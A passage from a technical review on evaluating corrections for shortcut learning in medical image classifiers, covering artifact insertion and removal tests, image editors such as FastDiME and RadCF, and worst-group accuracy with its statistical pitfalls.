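Incomplete filtering may explain part of the remainder. Xiang and colleagues report that 95.5% of the images they flagged had patches, and that they flagged 83.4% of all patch images. If those rates apply to the training set, about 1,200 patch images stayed in it. The patches come from a collection of benign lesions, so patches in the remaining data were rarer but still reliably indicated a benign lesion.

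Some of the improvement may also be unrelated to patches. Removing thousands of benign images makes malignant ones a larger share of the training set, which pushes the classifier towards "malignant" on all images. Inserting a patch then changes fewer predictions, even if it moves the score as far as before. The right sham control is to remove the same number of patch-free benign images and retrain. Measuring the scaled score change would also help, because a constant shift in all scores cancels out.

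Induced error has another weakness when used to compare two models. Xiang and colleagues calculated it separately for each classifier, on the malignant images that classifier got right before insertion, so the two percentages can refer to different images. For example, if the original model gets 90 of 100 malignant images right and adding a patch makes it misclassify 60 of those, its induced error is 67%. If the corrected model gets only the 60 easiest images right and misclassifies 30 of those with a patch, its induced error is 50%. Induced error has fallen by 17 points, yet each model recognizes 30 of the 100 cancers when a patch is present. Testers can avoid this problem by reporting sensitivity on the whole injected set and calculating induced error on the images that both models classified correctly before insertion.

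### How an injection test can mislead

A pasted artifact may not look like a real one, in which case the test measures the model's response to inputs it will never receive in practice. The 2023 version of Reveal to Revise gives an idea of the size of this problem. Pahde and colleagues tested models on real band-aids cropped from ISIC images, and separately trained models on an artificial label, the words "Clever Hans", added to some melanoma images. For uncorrected VGG16 models, the band-aid lowered accuracy from 80.1% to 71.5%, while the artificial label lowered it from 86.9% to 19.1%.

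Success on the artificial label didn't predict success on the real artifact either. With EfficientNet-B0, another image classifier, Augmentive ClArC (a-ClArC) raised accuracy on images with the artificial label from 30.2% to 79.4%. Accuracy on images with band-aids stayed at 80.1%, about five points below accuracy on clean images.

Using real specimens of the artifact wherever possible, and copying their lighting, sharpness and usual position, makes the insertions more realistic. Asking people to tell real examples from pasted ones exposes crude insertions. Another check is to run the uncorrected model on the pasted images. If the patches hardly change its scores, although other evidence shows that it relies on real artifacts, a low flip rate after the correction is not evidence that the correction worked.

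A test can also miss part of the problem when it uses the same artifact as the correction. In the 2025 evaluation, the team tested with the same circle, timestamp and brightness shift that it had put into the training data and then corrected for. That is a fair way to compare methods, but real artifacts vary more. Suppose green patches shift a layer's two neurons by (1, 0) and blue patches shift them by (0.6, 0.8). A CAV fitted to green patches is (1, 0), and projecting it out removes the green shift. The blue shift becomes (0, 0.8), so four fifths of its length remains. A test with only green patches would find no effect. Only the designs held back for the final test can reveal the remaining shift, so testers should report results for familiar and unfamiliar designs separately.

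The inserted artifact can also cover the lesion. The model's answer may then change because the cancer is hidden, which makes its reliance on the shortcut look greater than it is. Pahde and colleagues warned in 2023 that overlap limits the comparison between injected and original performance. Nauta and colleagues dealt with it by discarding 27% of their images, and found no significant difference when they put them back. However, large lesions are the most likely to overlap with a patch, so discarding images tends to exclude them from the test. Moving the patch to a free corner keeps the image in the test. Where there is no free space, a placebo in the same position shows how much of the effect comes from covering the lesion. A brightness shift can also destroy evidence by turning light grey areas pure white, so it has to be small enough to leave the relevant detail visible.

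The placebo also accounts for the disturbance that any pasted object causes. If a patch flips 12% of predictions and a neutral oval flips 1%, most of the effect is specific to the patch. If the oval flips 11%, the correction may have dealt with the shortcut, but the model is fragile and may still be unfit for use. A plain grey oval may resemble a colour patch closely enough to trigger the same response, so it is safer to use two placebos, one showing ordinary skin and one showing an unfamiliar object. For a brightness shift, a change in contrast that alters the pixels by the same average amount can serve as the placebo.

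Finally, a test with one position, size or colour covers only that case. The constant signal in the electrocardiogram experiment always occupied the first second of the same channel. In the 2023 experiment, the artificial label varied at random in size, position and rotation. Random variation is better than none, but averaging the results can hide a serious failure. If the flip rate is 2% in nine positions and 40% in the tenth, the average is 5.8%. Testers should vary position, size, colour and opacity systematically and report the worst combination along with the average. With many combinations, the worst one will look bad partly by chance, so testers should repeat that test on new images before drawing a conclusion.

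## Removing the artifact from test images

Removing an artifact from test images tests whether the model still finds the disease without its usual cue. In a pneumothorax, for example, air leaks into the space around a lung and makes the lung collapse. Doctors treat it by inserting a chest drain, so many archived X-rays of the condition show one. The patients who most need the diagnosis have no drain yet. Erasing the drains while leaving the collapsed lungs unchanged produces test images that resemble X-rays of these untreated patients. The match is imperfect because a working drain also shrinks the pneumothorax.

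A model can pass the insertion test and fail the removal test, or the reverse. Suppose it reports a pneumothorax whenever it detects either a drain or a collapsed lung. Adding a drain to a healthy patient's X-ray causes a false alarm, but erasing the drain from an X-ray with a visible collapse changes nothing. If the model has to detect both before it reports a pneumothorax, adding a drain to a healthy X-ray changes nothing, but erasing one makes the model miss the disease. Testers therefore need to run both tests and report results separately for diseased and healthy patients. The flip rate and the other paired scores work as they do for insertion. Sensitivity on the edited images of diseased patients is the most direct measure, because it is the share of cases the model finds without the artifact.

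### What each kind of editing leaves behind

Removing an object from an image leaves a space that has to be filled. The simplest filler is a black or grey mask. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) reports that blacking out regions pushes predictions towards unrelated classes and hinders the model's use of the rest of the image. In an example reproduced in *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a classifier labelled a partly masked photograph of a flatworm "crossword puzzle", apparently because of the pattern of the masked areas. The problem is worse with chest drains, because a black strip with the outline of a drain still looks like a drain. A large rectangle would hide the outline but cover more of the lung.

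Vision transformers process an image as a grid of patches, so testers can leave out the patches that contain the artifact. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* found that this reduces the bias substantially. In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi get a similar effect without changing any pixels, by blocking the model's attention to chosen patches in every layer. Both methods also remove the lung tissue around the drain, and neither works for networks such as VGG16 and ResNet50, which don't divide the image into patches.

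Inpainting, which Nauta and colleagues used to cover the coloured patches with artificial skin, avoids leaving a gap. In *PCXR-Copilot*, Li, Girten and colleagues (2026) measured what inpainting leaves behind in 1,000 chest X-rays from children in cardiac intensive care, with a median of 19 devices per image. The average difference in brightness between the device regions and the surrounding tissue fell from 29.3 to 9.6 grey levels, on a scale from 0 to 255, so about a third of the contrast remained. Some of the remaining contrast may be anatomical, because the most common device was a wire in the breastbone, and bone is brighter than lung. But Li and colleagues also saw traces of devices, particularly where the mask missed thin structures or where several devices overlapped. They had no device-free images of the same children for comparison. Inpainting leaves everything outside the mask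 unaltered, so testers know where to look for damage.

Diffusion models generate images by removing noise step by step. To edit an X-ray, the software adds noise and then removes it while steering the result towards a goal such as "no chest drain". This can handle changes that have no outline, but the model is trained on archives in which drains and pneumothoraces occur together. In *RadEdit*, Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023) warn that an editor asked to remove a pneumothorax may remove the drain as well. They also found that an earlier method, which changed only the area inside a mask, could leave sharp breaks at the mask's border. Their own method uses one mask for the region that has to change and another for the region that must not, and lets the rest of the image adjust to keep the picture consistent. To remove a drain, a tester would protect the collapsed lung with the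 second mask. This works only if the two regions barely overlap, but a drain often runs through the collapsed lung.

Pérez-García and colleagues also ran the test in reverse by removing the pneumothorax and keeping the drain. Their classifier still predicted a pneumothorax because it was detecting the drain. This version is useful when drains are hard to erase, but it depends on erasing the disease completely.

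### FastDiME: checking the test on models with a known bias

Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, tried a removal test on classifiers whose training data they had deliberately biased to different degrees. Their editor, FastDiME, produces counterfactuals, which are edited images showing what the originals would have looked like with the artifact added or removed. It is a diffusion model that a separate classifier steers towards "pacemaker" or "no pacemaker", with a penalty that keeps the result close to the original. After a warm-up period, it also compares the edited image with the original at each step and limits further changes to the areas that differ most. Weng and colleagues trained the steering classifier only on diseased patients, so that it would not confuse the artifact with the disease.

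The test has five steps.

1. Build three training sets in which 100%, 75% and 50% of the diseased images show the artifact. In the 50% set, the artifact does not predict the disease.
2. Train a disease classifier on each set.
3. Build a test set with equal numbers of images for every combination of disease and artifact.
4. Flip the artifact in every test image, removing it where it is present and adding it where it is absent.
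5. Compare each classifier's confidence in the disease before and after the edit, and check whether the change grows with the bias in the training data.

The pacemaker test used 388 X-rays and an enlarged heart as the diagnosis. The drain test used 1,728 X-rays and pneumothorax.

| Artifact | Diseased training images with it | AUC, test set with the training bias | AUC, balanced test set | Mean absolute change in confidence | Fall after removal | Rise after insertion |
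|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacemaker | 100% | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Pacemaker | 75% | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Pacemaker | 50% | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.12 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| Chest drain | 100% | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| Chest drain | 75% | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Chest drain | 50% | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.03 | −0.01 | 0.02 |

The AUC columns show that the biased training worked as intended. The most biased classifiers had an AUC of 0.98 on test images with the same bias and did far worse on balanced images. For both artifacts, the mean absolute change in confidence correctly ranks the three classifiers by how biased they are.

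Even the pacemaker classifier trained on balanced data had a mean absolute change of 0.12, close to the 0.15 of the moderately biased one. Its signed changes averaged almost zero, so the edits moved individual predictions up and down without a consistent direction. The signed fall after removal separates the two classifiers much better, at 0.14 for the biased one and −0.01 for the balanced one. A tester who reported only absolute changes could easily overlook a moderate shortcut.

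A small effect after removing the artifact is weak evidence that a correction worked. Removing drains lowered the most biased classifier's confidence by only 0.04, while adding them raised it by 0.22. A tester who only removed drains would conclude that this classifier hardly used them, even though its AUC was 0.98 with the bias and 0.65 without it. The editor may have left parts of the drains behind, since they are long and thin. The classifier may also have learned other signs of a treated patient, such as additional tubes, which the editing left in place.

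The drain results may also apply mainly to conspicuous drains. Weng and colleagues had no drain labels for patients without the disease, so they used another network to predict them and favoured the images with the most confident predictions.

Someone testing a correction can use graded classifiers like these as a scale if the architecture, editor and test images are the same. For example, if removing pacemakers lowers a corrected model's confidence by 0.14, the model behaves like one trained with the 75% bias, so the correction is incomplete.

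### Flipping the view of a chest X-ray

Some artifacts, such as the view in a frontal chest X-ray, can only be swapped, not erased. The beam passes through the patient either from back to front, usually with the patient standing, or from front to back, often with the patient lying in bed. Changing the view alters the whole image. In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) built an editor called RadCF that can change the view, and used it to test a correction.

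Xing and colleagues trained classifiers to detect effusion (fluid around the lungs) on sets of X-rays in which the view predicted the diagnosis to varying degrees. At the strongest bias, 0.95, 81% of back-to-front images showed an effusion, compared with 0.6% of front-to-back ones. The correction, counterfactual augmentation, added view-flipped copies to the training images. They compared it with duplicating images from the rare combinations of view and diagnosis, and with ordinary augmentation, which adds cropped, rotated and recoloured copies. The table gives the share of predictions that changed when they flipped the view of the test images.

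| Training | Bias 0.50 | Bias 0.75 | Bias 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 7.0% | 25.3% | 59.3% |
| Duplicated rare combinations | 21.4% | 30.7% | 46.8% |
| Ordinary augmentation | 8.8% | 26.3% | 65.5% |
| Counterfactual augmentation | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.5% |

Under the strongest bias, flipping the view changed 59.3% of predictions without a correction and 11.5% after counterfactual augmentation. For the classifiers trained at bias 0.50, which serve as the unbiased reference, the rates were 7.0% without a correction and 8.5% with augmentation. Measured against 7.0%, the correction removed about 91% of the excess. The fairer reference is 8.5%, because it comes from the same training procedure, and the procedure can itself change the rate. Duplicating images, for example, raised it to 21.4% even at bias 0.50.

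The remaining difference is three percentage points. The standard deviations across the five training splits were 2.0 points at bias 0.95 and 2.4 at bias 0.50. The splits are not quite independent, but if they were, the 90% confidence interval for the difference would be about 0.4 to 5.6 points. A tester using a two-point margin therefore could not certify that the corrected classifier matched the reference.

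The reference isn't entirely free of the shortcut either. At bias 0.50, effusions still appeared in 17.9% of the back-to-front images and 9.9% of the front-to-back ones. In a separate experiment with ten levels of bias, Xing and colleagues found that flipping the view changed 11% of predictions at the lowest level, rather than 7%. A reference taken from a different experiment can therefore be off by more than the difference the tester wants to measure.

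Stable predictions don't show that the model detects the disease. Under the strongest bias, the correction raised the AUC on view-flipped images from 0.531, which is close to guessing, to 0.683. Classifiers trained at bias 0.50 with the same correction reached 0.805. The corrected classifier had largely stopped reacting to the view but was still much worse at detecting effusions than one trained on less biased data.

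Xing and colleagues used different versions of RadCF to make the training and test images, because a classifier could otherwise have appeared robust just by learning one editor's quirks. Both versions learned from the same archive, though, so they may share some errors. As a control, the team altered the test images in ways that left the view unchanged, such as mirroring them or shifting their colours. The share of predictions that these changes affected stayed flat as the bias increased. However, the control images never passed through the editor, so this control can't measure how much of the effect comes from traces the editor leaves.

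### When the edit is wrong

A faulty edit can make a correction look worse or better than it is. Suppose a model ignores drains completely, but the editor erases the collapsed lung along with the drain in 30% of the images. The model rightly changes its answer for those images, so the tester records a flip rate of 30% instead of 0%.

Incomplete removal, by contrast, makes the test underestimate the model's reliance on the artifact. When Xing and colleagues used RadCF to add or remove devices in X-rays from a Brazilian archive, 73% of the edits were successful according to their device detector. If complete removal would flip 20% of predictions and failed edits change nothing, an editor with that success rate would flip about 15%. Traces can also hide reliance because, if a smooth strip remains where the drain was, the model may respond to the strip as it did to the drain, and the removal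 will seem to make no difference.

The editor may also share the model's bias, especially if both learned from the same archive. In *PRISM*, Kumar, Kriz and colleagues (2025) built an editor that changes chest X-rays according to text instructions. When they asked it to remove an enlarged heart, it also removed the pacemaker, a treatment for some heart conditions. It left the pacemaker in place when they asked it to remove an effusion from the same kind of image. The same association might cause an editor to shrink the heart when asked to remove a pacemaker. A model that correctly responded to the smaller heart would then seem to rely on the pacemaker.

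Kumar and colleagues also found a result that can be interpreted in two ways. They trained a classifier to identify effusions, enlarged hearts, normal X-rays and medical devices, then used PRISM to remove the devices from test images. In their examples, the classifier still predicted that devices were present. After they retrained it with PRISM's images added to the training data, it correctly predicted that there were none.

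They attribute this to a shortcut. Effusions and devices often occur together in the archive, so the original classifier probably inferred the devices from the effusion. On this interpretation, the edits were clean and revealed the classifier's bias.

Alternatively, the classifier may have detected remnants of the devices. Kumar and colleagues show cases in which PRISM failed to redraw the anatomy properly where tubes had been, and one in which removing the devices made the patient look more female. The retrained classifier's success doesn't rule this out, because it had trained on PRISM's output and may have learned to associate traces of PRISM's editing with the absence of devices.

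Two other results offer some support for the shortcut interpretation. When PRISM reproduced X-rays without editing them, the classifier's outputs barely changed, so passing an image through the editor had little effect by itself. But those images still contained their devices, so this result doesn't show whether remnants left after removal affect the classifier. Retraining also raised accuracy on real test images, from 0.80 to 0.88 for effusions and from 0.86 to 0.88 for devices, but these images came from the same archive, where effusions and devices tend to occur together.

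Real X-rays that show an effusion but no devices would be more informative. If the original classifier also detects devices in those images, that would strongly support the shortcut interpretation. If it doesn't, radiologists should check the edited images for remnants of the devices. Testing the retrained classifier on images from a different editor would show whether it had only learned to recognize traces of PRISM's editing.

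### Checking the edits

Expert reviewers can spot obvious errors in edited images. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) tested an editor that adds diseases to chest X-rays. A radiologist and a radiology resident each assessed 400 edited images without knowing what the editor had been asked to add. They judged 745 of the 800 images (93%) realistic, but the review included no real X-rays for comparison. The readers also found a serious fault. They often saw an enlarged heart when the editor had been asked to add a different condition. This happened in 35% to 50% of the images for most of these conditions, and in 92% of those for fluid in the lungs.

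Reviewers should see the edited images mixed with real, artifact-free ones, without knowing which are which. For each image, they should say whether they see the artifact, whether they see the disease, and whether the image looks edited. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers can still miss subtle changes that affect a classifier.

An artifact detector can check every image, but it has to be independent of both the editor and the model under test. The result also depends on the choice of detector. Six public classifiers gave estimated success rates ranging from 32.0% to 47.2% for the same RadCF edits, which were meant to add or remove an effusion. Testers should therefore use several detectors and compare how often each one detects the artifact in edited images with how often it does so in real images without the artifact.

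A detector trained on real drains may miss the smudge left by a removed drain. To find such traces, testers can train another classifier to distinguish edited images from real artifact-free ones. If the classifier succeeds, the edit has left traces, although they may not affect the model under test. To check that the edit hasn't removed the signs of disease, testers can use a disease detector that couldn't have learned the shortcut because it was trained only on images without the artifact.

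Null edits measure the effect of editing itself. The tester runs the editor on images that have nothing to remove, or fills in drain-shaped strips on X-rays without drains. These edits serve the same purpose as the placebo in an insertion test. If removing real drains changes 8% of predictions and the null edits change 6%, most of the apparent effect may come from the editing.

Real images of the same patient with and without the artifact make image editing unnecessary. They are easiest to get for skin markings, because a clinician can photograph a mole before and after drawing on the skin. According to Healio's *avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images for analysis training* (2019), Julia Winkler and colleagues used images of 130 lesions with and without markings. For the benign moles, a classifier's mean melanoma score was 0.16 without markings and 0.54 with them.

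Pairs of chest X-rays are harder to use because doctors usually take out a drain once the lung has recovered, so the disease tends to disappear along with the artifact. Testers would have to select pairs in which radiologists see the same disease in both images. General similarity scores can't replace this selection because they depend on the network used to compute them. When Cooke and colleagues compared their edited X-rays with real follow-up scans taken within two years, the edited images were closer to the originals than the follow-ups were when measured with one network, but further away when measured with another.

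Even a few dozen well-matched pairs of images, one with the artifact and one without, can help validate an editor. The tester removes the artifact from the first image and compares the model's score for the edited image with its score for the real artifact-free one. If the two scores differ consistently across pairs, the editor is not ready to use on the rest of the test set.

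## Measuring accuracy in the worst group

Testers can avoid the risks of editing images if the archive already contains conflicting cases, such as pneumothoraces without a chest drain and healthy lungs with one. They group the unedited test images by label and by whether the artifact is present, then compute the model's accuracy in each group. This is the most direct test of claim (d), that the model performs well where the artifact's correlation with the label differs.

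### The two measures and their origin

Suppose group r contains n_r test images and the model classifies c_r of them correctly. Its accuracy in that group is A_r = c_r / n_r. With m groups,

average group accuracy = (A₁ + … + A_m) / m

worst-group accuracy = min(A₁, …, A_m)

A binary label and a binary artifact divide the examples into four groups. Ordinary accuracy weights each group by its size, so it mostly reflects accuracy on the aligned groups. Average group accuracy, which some papers call unbiased accuracy, weights all groups equally. It is the accuracy the model would have on a test set in which the artifact did not predict the label.

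Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made worst-group accuracy a standard measure in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They assumed that future data could mix the groups in any proportions. The expected loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the groups' losses, so it is highest when the mixture contains only the group with the highest loss. Group distributionally robust optimization, or Group DRO, trains a model to minimize that highest loss. Likewise, a model whose true worst-group accuracy is 80% will score at least 80% on any mixture of the groups. This no longer holds if the images within a group change, for example because a hospital buys a new scanner.

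Two of their datasets became common benchmarks. For Waterbirds, they pasted photographs of birds onto backgrounds, mostly matching waterbirds with water and landbirds with land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the task is to recognize blond hair and the shortcut is gender. Blond men appear in 1,387 of the 162,770 training images. The table gives ordinary test accuracy followed by worst-group accuracy, in percent.

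| Regularization | Waterbirds, standard training | Waterbirds, Group DRO | CelebA, standard training | CelebA, Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 97.3 / 60.0 | 97.4 / 76.9 | 94.8 / 41.1 | 94.7 / 41.1 |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 95.7 / 21.3 | 96.6 / 84.6 | 95.8 / 37.8 | 93.5 / 86.7 |
| Early stopping | 93.8 / 6.7 | 93.2 / 86.0 | 94.6 / 25.0 | 91.8 / 88.3 |

Ordinary accuracy stays between 91.8% and 97.4% throughout, while worst-group accuracy ranges from 6.7% to 88.3%. The standard Waterbirds models differ by 53 points in worst-group accuracy, although none was corrected. A corrected model therefore needs to be compared with an uncorrected baseline trained with the same regularization and stopping rule. The test images must also be new to the model. With the default settings, standard training reached at least 99.9% accuracy in the worst group of the training images, because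 the networks had memorized the few images that conflicted with the shortcut.

In the toy model with score 2x + w·a, worst-group accuracy is highest at w = 0, so unlike accuracy on reversed data, it doesn't rise with overcorrection. But it doesn't detect every kind of reliance on the artifact. All four groups have the same accuracy in the model where the artifact only determines whether noise raises or lowers the score.

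### Forming the groups

The skin-lesion archive has no malignant lesions with patches, so the minimum accuracy over the other three groups would leave out the most dangerous case. *Out of Spuriousity* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2024) filled the gap by pasting patches beside malignant lesions. The uncorrected model had an average accuracy of 86.9% and a worst-group accuracy of 34.4%. The paper's correction, which prunes the network to a subnetwork, raised worst-group accuracy to 75.1%. Testing on a group made this way is an injection test, so it needs the same checks for realism and overlap as other injection tests. Le and colleagues also used pasted images to train two competing methods, which may have adapted to the pasting as well as the patches.

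The worst group can differ from the minority group, which is the one with the fewest training images. Le and colleagues point out that the minority group depends only on the data, while the worst group can change from model to model. A correction may raise accuracy on the minority group so much that another group becomes the worst, so testers should report the accuracy of every group.

Errors in the artifact labels can make a bad model look good. Suppose a class contains 490 aligned and 10 conflicting images, and the model classifies 99% of the aligned images correctly but only 2% of the conflicting ones. A detector that judges the artifact's presence correctly 95% of the time will assign about 34 images to the conflicting group, but 24 or 25 of them will be aligned. The model's measured accuracy in the conflicting group will then be about 72% instead of 2%. Checking the 34 images by hand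 would correct most of the error, though it wouldn't find conflicting images that the detector had missed.

This calculation assumes that the detector's mistakes are unrelated to the model's. The detector may miss a faint drain that also has little effect on the model, in which case the detector's accuracy isn't enough to calculate the error. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) addresses a similar problem, measuring disparities between ethnic groups when analysts can only estimate each person's ethnicity. It proposes a bound on the resulting bias rather than an exact figure.

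### The April 2026 reproducibility study

Delzer and Bender compared five corrections on five datasets, in a setting where conflicting images were very scarce. They treated features such as gender the same way as artifacts.

| Dataset | Task | Shortcut | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | Is a small square dark or bright? | Brightness of the background | 400 per group |
| CelebA Smiling | Is the person smiling? | Opacity of an added watermark | 4,850 per group |
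| CelebA Blond | Is the person blond? | Gender | 20,260, with 165 in the smallest group |
| Camelyon17 | Does the tissue contain breast cancer metastases? | Colour cast, which differs by hospital | 1,700 per group |
| Follicles | Is an ovarian follicle at an early stage or growing? | Size of the follicle | About 150 in total |

Each of the first four datasets had two versions. In the symmetric version, 98% of the images in each class followed the correlation. In the asymmetric version, 98% of the images in one class did, and the other class was evenly split. Each version had 800 training and 200 validation images, which left 8 training and 2 validation images in each minority group. The Follicles dataset kept its natural proportions.

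For each version, Delzer and Bender trained a ResNet-18, a small image-classification network, and kept the checkpoint with the highest ordinary validation accuracy. On symmetric Squares, the selected model had a validation accuracy of 97.5%, but on the balanced test set its average group accuracy was 51.1% and its worst-group accuracy was 1.8%. It had learned to classify the background and memorized the 16 conflicting training images.

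They then corrected these models with the five methods: Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), which retrains the last layer; Group DRO; P-ClArC followed by further training; RR-ClArC; and Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD). The first four used the true artifact labels. The table gives average group accuracy followed by worst-group accuracy, in percent.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
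|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 / 1.8 | 52.1 / 4.8 | 61.3 / 50.3 | 78.6 / 37.3 | 79.6 / 53.6 | 94.5 / 88.3 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 / 12.0 | 73.9 / 50.0 | 77.1 / 58.8 | 85.2 / 63.0 | 92.4 / 81.0 | 91.5 / 78.0 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 / 7.3 | 57.5 / 34.1 | 56.3 / 4.8 | 65.9 / 27.6 | 68.7 / 32.6 | 79.6 / 51.2 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 / 1.0 | 58.2 / 1.5 | 64.0 / 42.7 | 65.6 / 14.3 | 80.5 / 65.4 | 86.6 / 84.4 |
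| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 / 38.2 | 73.1 / 35.8 | 73.0 / 39.4 | 74.4 / 38.8 | 74.5 / 55.8 | 79.1 / 52.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 / 40.6 | 76.9 / 41.8 | 77.2 / 43.0 | 77.1 / 55.8 | 78.6 / 66.1 | 87.2 / 67.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 / 9.2 | 63.2 / 23.0 | 72.6 / 53.9 | 72.1 / 62.6 | 81.3 / 68.7 | 78.7 / 45.9 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 / 42.1 | 81.8 / 60.5 | 81.0 / 75.6 | 81.5 / 65.3 | 75.1 / 54.9 | 75.4 / 36.2 |
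| Follicles | 72.5 / 48.1 | 82.7 / 70.8 | 79.2 / 66.7 | 76.6 / 66.7 | 79.8 / 66.7 | 83.9 / 66.7 |

CFKD had the highest average group accuracy on six of the nine datasets, but unlike the other methods, it had help from a model trained on balanced data, which stood in for a human expert and judged the images that CFKD generated. DFR was at a disadvantage because Delzer and Bender had it reuse training images to give every method the same data. The models already classified most of those images perfectly, so DFR had little left to learn from them.

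A correction sometimes moves average group accuracy and worst-group accuracy in opposite directions. On symmetric Smiling, Group DRO raised the average across the four groups from 51.3% to 56.3% but lowered worst-group accuracy from 7.3% to 4.8%. With 4,850 test images per group, sampling error is too small to explain the drop. On asymmetric Camelyon17, RR-ClArC lowered the average from 75.4% to 75.1% but raised worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 54.9%.

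Corrections can rank differently on average accuracy than on worst-group accuracy. On symmetric Camelyon17, CFKD beat P-ClArC on average (78.7% against 72.1%) but was far behind in the worst group (45.9% against 62.6%). Delzer and Bender treat the average as their main measure because they consider no group more important than another. A clinic that screens for cancer would probably disagree, since missing a tumour does more harm than a false alarm.

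Delzer and Bender also tested what happens when nobody has labelled the artifact. They used Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which clusters images by the heatmaps that explain the model's predictions. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable groups. They therefore outlined the clusters by hand, but still found no usable grouping for four of the nine datasets. In Camelyon17, SpRAy picked out a black bar on some images instead of the colour cast, and in CelebA Blond it often grouped the portraits by background colour.

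The next table compares worst-group accuracy with true labels and with SpRAy labels. The test set had true labels in both cases, so the differences come from the correction and the choice of model.

| Dataset | DFR: true / SpRAy | Group DRO: true / SpRAy | P-ClArC: true / SpRAy | RR-ClArC: true / SpRAy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 4.8 / 5.0 | 50.3 / 49.0 | 37.3 / 39.7 | 53.6 / 75.2 |
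| Squares, asymmetric | 50.0 / 45.2 | 58.8 / 56.0 | 63.0 / 32.2 | 81.0 / 73.8 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 34.1 / 18.8 | 4.8 / 40.8 | 27.6 / 34.6 | 32.6 / 12.6 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 60.5 / 57.5 | 75.6 / 38.6 | 65.3 / 32.2 | 54.9 / 34.7 |
| Follicles | 70.8 / 66.7 | 66.7 / 59.3 | 66.7 / 66.7 | 66.7 / 45.8 |

SpRAy labels lowered worst-group accuracy in 14 of the 20 comparisons, but some of the exceptions are large. On symmetric Smiling, only 6 of the 30 images that SpRAy assigned to one minority group belonged there, yet Group DRO's worst-group accuracy rose from 4.8% to 40.8%. On symmetric Squares, the labels were almost perfect, yet RR-ClArC's worst-group accuracy changed by more than 21 points. Label quality can't explain changes like these. Delzer and Bender attribute them mainly to using only two validation images per minority group to choose the models.

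The ranking of corrections on one dataset is also a poor guide to their ranking on another. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) found that methods with higher worst-group scores on Waterbirds tended to have lower ones on NICO++, another benchmark. The best method on Waterbirds was the second-worst on NICO++.

### How many images the worst group needs

For an accuracy p measured on n independent images, the 95% margin of error is approximately

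1.96 √(p(1 − p) / n)

On symmetric CelebA Blond, RR-ClArC classified 92 of the 165 images in the worst group correctly. That is 55.8%, with a margin of error of 7.6 points, so the interval runs from about 48% to 63%. CFKD scored 52.1%, only six images fewer, which is too small a difference to rank the two methods. DFR classified four fewer images correctly than the uncorrected model, too few to show that it made the worst group worse.

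To measure an accuracy of 85% to within three points either way, testers need about 540 images from the worst group. If that group makes up 1% of the archive, they would have to collect about 54,000 images at random. Searching specifically for conflicting cases takes much less work, and it doesn't distort the accuracy within a group as long as the search doesn't favour easy images or conspicuous artifacts.

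With two validation images, the only possible scores are 0%, 50% and 100%. Getting both right is compatible with a true accuracy as low as 16%. This makes it very hard to choose between versions of a correction. Suppose there is one minority group, and 50 candidate models each classify 30% of it correctly. If their results were independent, four or five of them would get both images right by luck. A good model with a true accuracy of 85% would miss at least one image 28% of the time.

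Delzer and Bender's searches had this problem. For P-ClArC on asymmetric CelebA Blond, validation accuracy was highest with the projection after layer 1, but test accuracy was highest with it after layer 6. On Follicles, their selected P-ClArC model used a classifier-based CAV and had an average group accuracy of 76.6%. The same settings with a pattern-CAV gave 81.1%. Methods with few settings, such as Group DRO and DFR, had fewer candidate models, so a bad one was less likely to be selected by luck.

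Taking the lowest measured group accuracy biases the estimate downward. If a model's true accuracy is 85% in all four groups, the lowest measured accuracy will average about 81% with 100 test images per group, and about 77% with 25. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) shows that common summaries of differences between groups have the same kind of bias because they ignore the sampling error in each group. Repeatedly resampling the test images to estimate the uncertainty adds further variation that a simple bias correction doesn't account for.

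This bias penalizes successful corrections most. If one group's accuracy is 2% and the others' are near 99%, the minimum will almost always come from the same group and have little bias. As a correction makes the groups more equal, the minimum increasingly reflects bad luck. Testers can avoid this by naming the group of greatest concern before the test, or by using half of the test images to find the worst group and the other half to measure its accuracy. The second method gives an unbiased result for the group they picked, but if two groups are close, they may pick the wrong one.

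Tuning a correction on the same measurement used to report its accuracy inflates the result. If 20 versions of a correction all have a true worst-group accuracy of 70%, and a tester measures each on its own independent sample of 165 images and reports the best score, that score will average about 77%. Testing all 20 on the same images would usually reduce the inflation, but removing it requires testing the chosen version on images that weren't used to choose it.

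Worst-group accuracy can also vary widely between training runs. In *CHOQOLATE*, Kazmierczak, Cohen and Clausel (2026) built a classifier that scores images against named concepts, then set the weights of the spurious concepts to zero. Worst-group accuracy rose from 46.5% to 68.3% on Waterbirds and from 23.9% to 37.8% on CelebA, with standard deviations after the correction of 10.1 and 12.0 points. Kazmierczak et al. attribute this spread to the small size of the worst group. Group size is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because a version trained without the spurious concepts had standard deviations of only 3.5 and 1.5 points on the same benchmarks. Removing concepts after training seems inherently less predictable than training without them.

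### What a better score is evidence for

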